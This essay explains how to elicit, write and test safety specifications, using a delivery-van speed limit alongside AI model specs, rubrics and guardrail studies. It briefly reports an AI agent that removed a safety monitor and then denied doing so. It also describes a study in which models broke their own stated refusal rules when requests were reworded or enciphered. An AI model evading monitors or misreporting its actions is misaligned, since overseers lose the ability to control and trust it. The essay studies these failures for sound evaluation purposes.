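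In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) wrote eight rules for judging a chatbot's responses and checked them for such gaps. The rules were based on ten attributes, such as the topic of the request and whether the response is a refusal. A program that tests logical conditions confirmed that no two rules could give the same case different verdicts. But no rule covered 476 (9%) of the 5,120 possible combinations of attribute values.

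In the published rules, 384 of these gaps are combinations with a topic the researchers class as out of scope, such as gambling. The other 92 involve a plain question about a sensitive topic, with no request for instructions and no educational, historical or fictional purpose. The 9% is a share of possible combinations, not of real conversations, but people surely ask plain questions about sensitive topics often.

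When no rule applies, Lyu and Rahmani's program abstains, so a developer can count and investigate the gaps. But a van has to drive at some speed, so its rules should end with a default, such as the lowest limit that could apply.

Even complete rules fail if the system misjudges whether their conditions are met. Lyu and Rahmani had a language model assign the attributes and compared its answers with those of six people. On whether a request asked for step-by-step instructions, the model matched the people on 139 of 182 prompts, and all 43 errors were false alarms. For 8 of the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, the model refused or offered support instead of classifying the prompt, so the rules got no input.

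### Rubrics, decided cases and deferral

*HealthBench* (2025), by Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tests chatbots on 5,000 health conversations. Its rubrics were written by 262 physicians who had practiced across 60 countries, and contain 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model checks which criteria each response meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible.

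Adding up rubric points is dangerous for a safety limit because points earned elsewhere can make up for missing a critical item. Suppose a rubric for answering a user with chest pain gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 25 for a clear explanation, relevant questions and a calm tone. A response that earns everything but the ambulance points scores 25/35, or 71%, while one that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 29%. A team that uses a rubric for a safety limit should make the critical items pass-or-fail and check them before adding up any points.

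Decided cases work best in pairs close to the limit. If the van's examples mark 5 mph as acceptable and 40 mph as unacceptable, the limit could be anywhere in between, whereas a pair at 12 and 13 mph leaves little doubt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar aim for the Model Spec, the company's public rulebook for its models. The rulebook's short examples are often near an important decision boundary, and most show both a compliant and a noncompliant response.

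OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious fault if the examples are meant to locate a limit.

Deferral suits dangers that experts recognize but can't describe, and questions on which they still disagree. An instruction to defer has to include something safe to do in the meantime and a trigger that the system can detect. Telling the system to "ask when unsure" doesn't help when it is confidently wrong.

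### What developers publish and whom they consult

The Model Spec combines most of these forms. It has hard rules that users can't override, defaults that they can, lists of considerations for gray areas, and examples. The October version groups them under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules are still defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

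Anthropic made a similar change in January 2026, when it published a new constitution for its model Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the earlier instructions to new situations. The new document explains Anthropic's intentions and the reasons behind them. It also keeps some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons (Azar, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*).

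Reasons help with cases that the writers didn't foresee. A system given the reason why the van slows down past tall vehicles could work out that a hedge is just as dangerous. But a tester can check whether a van exceeded 12 mph much more easily than whether it acted with care, so an important limit needs both a reason and a measurable threshold.

The Model Spec also states who may override each rule. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved its principle on controlling the side effects of a model's actions from the "root" level to the "user" level, where a user can explicitly override it. He regrets the change, although it may make little practical difference. The van's specification should do the same for its rules. For example, it could let a dispatcher change the order of deliveries but not the speed past a hidden sidewalk.

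Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses much about how it obtained limits from outside experts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) thanks "external reviewers" in its acknowledgments without naming them. OpenAI says that anyone at the company can propose changes to the Model Spec, that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that public feedback has led to many revisions. It also says that much of the text summarizes existing work on safety and policy. Expert advice may enter the Model Spec through that work, for instance from the workshops in which mental health experts helped OpenAI draft rules. But readers can't trace a rule back to the experts, the questions they answered or the points on which they disagreed.

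*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance for developers on writing specifications and lists eight open problems. A reasonable minimum would be to record beside each limit who contributed to it, what they were asked to judge, who dissented and why.

### Whether a model follows the text

OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. According to Constantin, the company disclosed a week before the October version came out that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

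A model may also state a limit and then cross it, as the van driver does when she says 15 mph and drives at 18. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) asked four older models to state their rules for 45 kinds of harmful request, then sent them such requests in separate conversations. On average, behavior matched the stated rule 25% of the time for Llama 3.3 and 80% for o4-mini, though o4-mini gave no usable rule for 13 of the 45 kinds. In most violations, the model had said it would always refuse. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original requests but only 23% of reworded ones.

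These figures may exaggerate the problem. The reworded requests include translations and ciphers, but the first check on each response looked for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could count a refusal in another language as compliance. One of the four models, DeepSeek-V3.1, was also the judge. Even so, a developer shouldn't treat a model's correct explanation of a limit as evidence that the model will respect it.

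Some developers extract rules from examples instead of writing a full policy. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used recordings to test how well language models predict which of an AI agent's actions will break a safety rule. The models received the full written policy, rules extracted from training examples or, in household tasks only, general safety advice. They often had high accuracy but missed many risky actions, particularly in household tasks when they were given extracted rules or general advice.

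High accuracy is easy to achieve when most actions are safe. The comparison favors the full policy because the benchmark judged every action by that policy's rules. But the van company is in a similar position, since a danger missing from its recordings can still kill someone.

### When experts say one thing and do another

The company's own sources will sometimes conflict. If drivers say 12 mph and their trackers show 15, averaging the two gives 13.5, which nobody has proposed or tested. It is better to find out why they differ:

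1. List the situations that the interviews, panel ratings or trackers distinguish. For each, write down the stated limit, the panel's limit, the learned limit and any physical calculation.
2. Accept limits that agree to within the drivers' usual variation from month to month.
3. For each conflict, find a recorded pass that shows it and make a clip that stops before the outcome.
4. Show the clip to several drivers without saying who was driving. Ask whether the speed is acceptable and what would change their answer. Promise that nobody will face discipline for what the recording shows.
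5. Revise the rule and record the reason. Keep the clip with the drafting cases and out of the final test.
6. If the conflict remains, use the strictest credible limit until somebody with the authority to decide has done so.

The direction of a conflict suggests where to look first.

| Drivers say | Drivers do | Suspect | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 mph past a tall van | 15 mph | Drift | Compare different years, and busy days with quiet ones |
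| 12 mph past a tall van | 18 mph where a railing lines the sidewalk | An overstated rule | Show the clip with and without the railing |
| 20 mph past low cars | 14 mph at dusk | A missing cue | Compare the same street at noon |
| 20 mph past low cars | 14 mph just before a stop sign | No temptation to go faster | Work out how much time 20 mph would save |

Suppose the drivers used to pass tall vans at 12 mph, still do on quiet days, and reject a clip of a pass at 15. The records then show drift, so the limit stays at 12. Before concluding this, the company should check the trackers, because a device that reads 3 mph too high would produce the same conflict.

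Where there is a railing, the drivers go at 18 mph on quiet days too. They accept the clip, but reject it when an engineer edits out the railing. Their stated rule was therefore too broad, and the specification needs an exception for places with a railing.

The drivers slow down when passing low cars at dusk, though they never mentioned it. One driver, watching the clip, says she can no longer see between the cars once the light fades. The danger is again a hidden sidewalk, so the drivers agree that the 12 mph limit should apply.

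The stop sign requires no change to the specification. Driving the last 20 meters before the sign at 20 mph instead of 14 would save about one second, so the drivers have no reason to go faster. If the company treated 14 mph as a limit, it would prohibit driving at higher but safe speeds on streets without a stop sign.

### Acceptance tests

A rule may fit the cases its authors discussed and fail on others. The company should therefore set aside cases for the final test before drafting begins, and have drivers judge them without seeing the draft. It should reserve whole streets, because clips from the same street have the same sightlines and often the same parked vans.

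Drivers should judge some of these cases twice, several weeks apart. If 2% of their "unacceptable" verdicts are slips, even a perfect specification will seem to wrongly permit about 6 of 300 cases they called unacceptable. The company should have the drivers recheck the cases where their verdicts differed from the specification's, along with a sample where the verdicts matched. Rechecking only the disagreements would reveal only the slips that make the specification look worse than it is.

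A second panel from other depots should judge the same cases. If the specification matches the first panel's judgments much better than the second's, it may reflect habits particular to the first group.

Testers should count wrong permissions and wrong prohibitions separately, because a specification that never lets a van move contains no wrong permissions. Zhao and colleagues showed that a safety score alone can be misleading. They reversed the predictions sent to a guard program, so that it blocked actions it would have allowed and vice versa. One agent's safety score rose from 85 to 90 out of 100, while its task-completion score fell from 82 to 14.

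One error can also fall while the other rises. Lyu and Rahmani trained a model on labels their rules had produced. The share of harmless but dangerous-looking prompts it refused fell from 45% to 41%, but the share of toxic prompts it refused also fell, from 86% to 85%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong permission is than a wrong refusal, which the team should decide before seeing the results.

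Suppose the specification permits a fraction *p* of the cases that drivers judge unacceptable. The chance that a test with 300 independent unacceptable cases reveals no wrong permission is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

If the test finds no wrong permissions, the company can be 95% confident that their rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limit, except in very small tests.

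| Unacceptable cases tested, with none permitted | Highest rate of wrong permissions at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the test finds one wrong permission in 300 cases, the bound rises to 1.6%. To get back to 1%, the company would need about 473 cases with only one wrong permission among them.

The bound depends on the number of unacceptable cases. If drivers accept 270 of 300 clips, the bound is 9.5%, because only the other 30 could have revealed a wrong permission. The cases must also be independent. If the 300 clips come from ten streets, and the specification gets each street either entirely right or entirely wrong, the company has only ten independent cases and the bound is 26%.

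The bound covers only cases like those in the sample. If no clip shows a leaking fuel tanker, a perfect result is no evidence about leaking tankers. The company should keep a separate list of rare, serious cases, require the van to pass every one, and exclude them when calculating the rate.

A test set also becomes less informative with reuse. Suppose a company tries 20 unrelated drafts on the same 300 unacceptable cases, and each draft wrongly permits 1% of such cases. Each draft has a 5% chance of a perfect score, so the chance that at least one gets it is about 63%. After revising a specification in response to failures on a test set, the company needs new cases to test it again.

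Even a rate of 1% may be too high. Suppose a fleet makes 100,000 passes a day, and in one of every thousand the van would do something unacceptable unless the specification forbade it. At a 1% rate, the specification wrongly permits one unacceptable action a day. Most would injure nobody, but the company couldn't conclude from this test that strikes are as rare as one in 10 million passes. Showing that would take about 30 million passes without a strike, or 300 days of driving, so the company also has to rely on stopping distances and near misses.

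Published tests of model specifications are much less thorough than this. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three prompts per clause. A model that passed three out of three could still fail on up to 63% of similar prompts. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded the responses. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that the test gives only a low-resolution picture and uses simple, everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model.

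Their method of checking the rubrics is worth copying. For each prompt, they wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or noncompliant, and compared these labels with the results of grading with the rubric. When the two differed, they checked the rubric, the grader's reading of it and the human label for mistakes.

### The van's limit after testing

Suppose the company tests its revised limit on 300 unacceptable and 400 acceptable cases. The specification wrongly permits three of the unacceptable cases, which gives an upper bound of about 2.6% on the rate of wrong permissions. It wrongly prohibits 24 of the acceptable cases, or 6%.

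All three wrong permissions involve a bus stopped on the other side of the street. The near sidewalk is in full view, so the rule allows 20 mph, but passengers may hurry across from behind the bus. The second driver had given the same reason for slowing down near an ice cream truck, but the writers had recorded only the truck. They replace the truck condition with a broader one covering anything likely to draw people across the street.

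To understand the wrong prohibitions, engineers rerun the rule on hand-labeled cues, and 18 of the 24 errors disappear. In those cases, the van's system had misclassified glare as a hidden sidewalk, so the van needs better cameras or software and the limit can stay as it is. Raising the limit to reduce these errors would have made the van more dangerous wherever a vehicle does hide the sidewalk.

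After the changes, the company tests the van on 300 new cases and finds no wrong permissions. The specification now applies on any road surface.

| Situation | Limit | Target speed | Source and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk visible behind parked vehicles | 20 mph | 18 mph | Interviews: the van can see anyone about to step out |
| Sidewalk hidden | 12 mph | 11 mph | Interviews and panel: a child may step out 6 meters ahead |
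| Low cars at dusk | 12 mph | 11 mph | Trackers, then drivers' verdicts: the cars can hide a child |
| Something likely to draw people across the street | 12 mph | 11 mph | Second driver and failed test cases: people may cross without looking |
| Outside the school when children are leaving | 10 mph | 9 mph | Interviews: many children cut between vehicles |
| Wall or railing that keeps people off the road | 20 mph | 18 mph | Second driver and trackers: nobody can step out |
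| Van can't tell which situation applies | Lowest limit that could apply | 1 or 2 mph lower | Default to close gaps |
| Police holding traffic | Stop | 0 mph | State handbook: ask a remote operator before passing |

The row for walls and railings overrides the rows for hidden sidewalks and low cars at dusk. In all other cases where two rows apply, the van follows the lower limit. For example, it may not do 20 mph past the school when children are leaving, even if there is a railing. The company keeps the clips each row is based on with the table, so that a new engineer can see what the drivers meant by "hidden". It also records the strike rate that the city has accepted and the estimates used to compare the limits with that rate.

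### When to ask the experts again

Not every change requires new interviews. The table separates events that call for new arithmetic or tests from those that call for new knowledge.

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| Different brakes or heavier loads | Recalculate the limits and targets, then test again |
| New driving software or sensors | Repeat the acceptance test with new cases |
| City changes the acceptable strike rate | Recalculate the limits from the estimated rates |
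| Snow, night rounds or a new kind of street | Hold new interviews with drivers who know those conditions |
| Injury or near miss that the rules didn't anticipate | Interview those involved and build contrasting cases |
| Supervisors often overrule the van in one situation | Show drivers clips of it |
| Van uses the default for unclear situations much more often | Find out what it can't classify, then ask drivers about it |

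OpenAI similarly updates the Model Spec in response to public feedback, problems that staff notice in development and testing, changes in policy, and new capabilities or products. New capabilities are a particularly good reason to return to the experts. For example, clinicians who have only judged what a chatbot may tell a patient would still need to judge what it may do once it can book appointments and renew prescriptions.

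When a trigger depends on a count, the company should choose the threshold in advance and allow for chance. If the van normally uses its default for unclear situations ten times a day, it will use it about 4 to 16 times on most days even if nothing has changed. The company therefore has no reason to call the drivers in after one day with 14 uses, but it probably does if the average over a week is 14. After even one serious near miss, the company should interview the people involved within days, before they have settled on an explanation.
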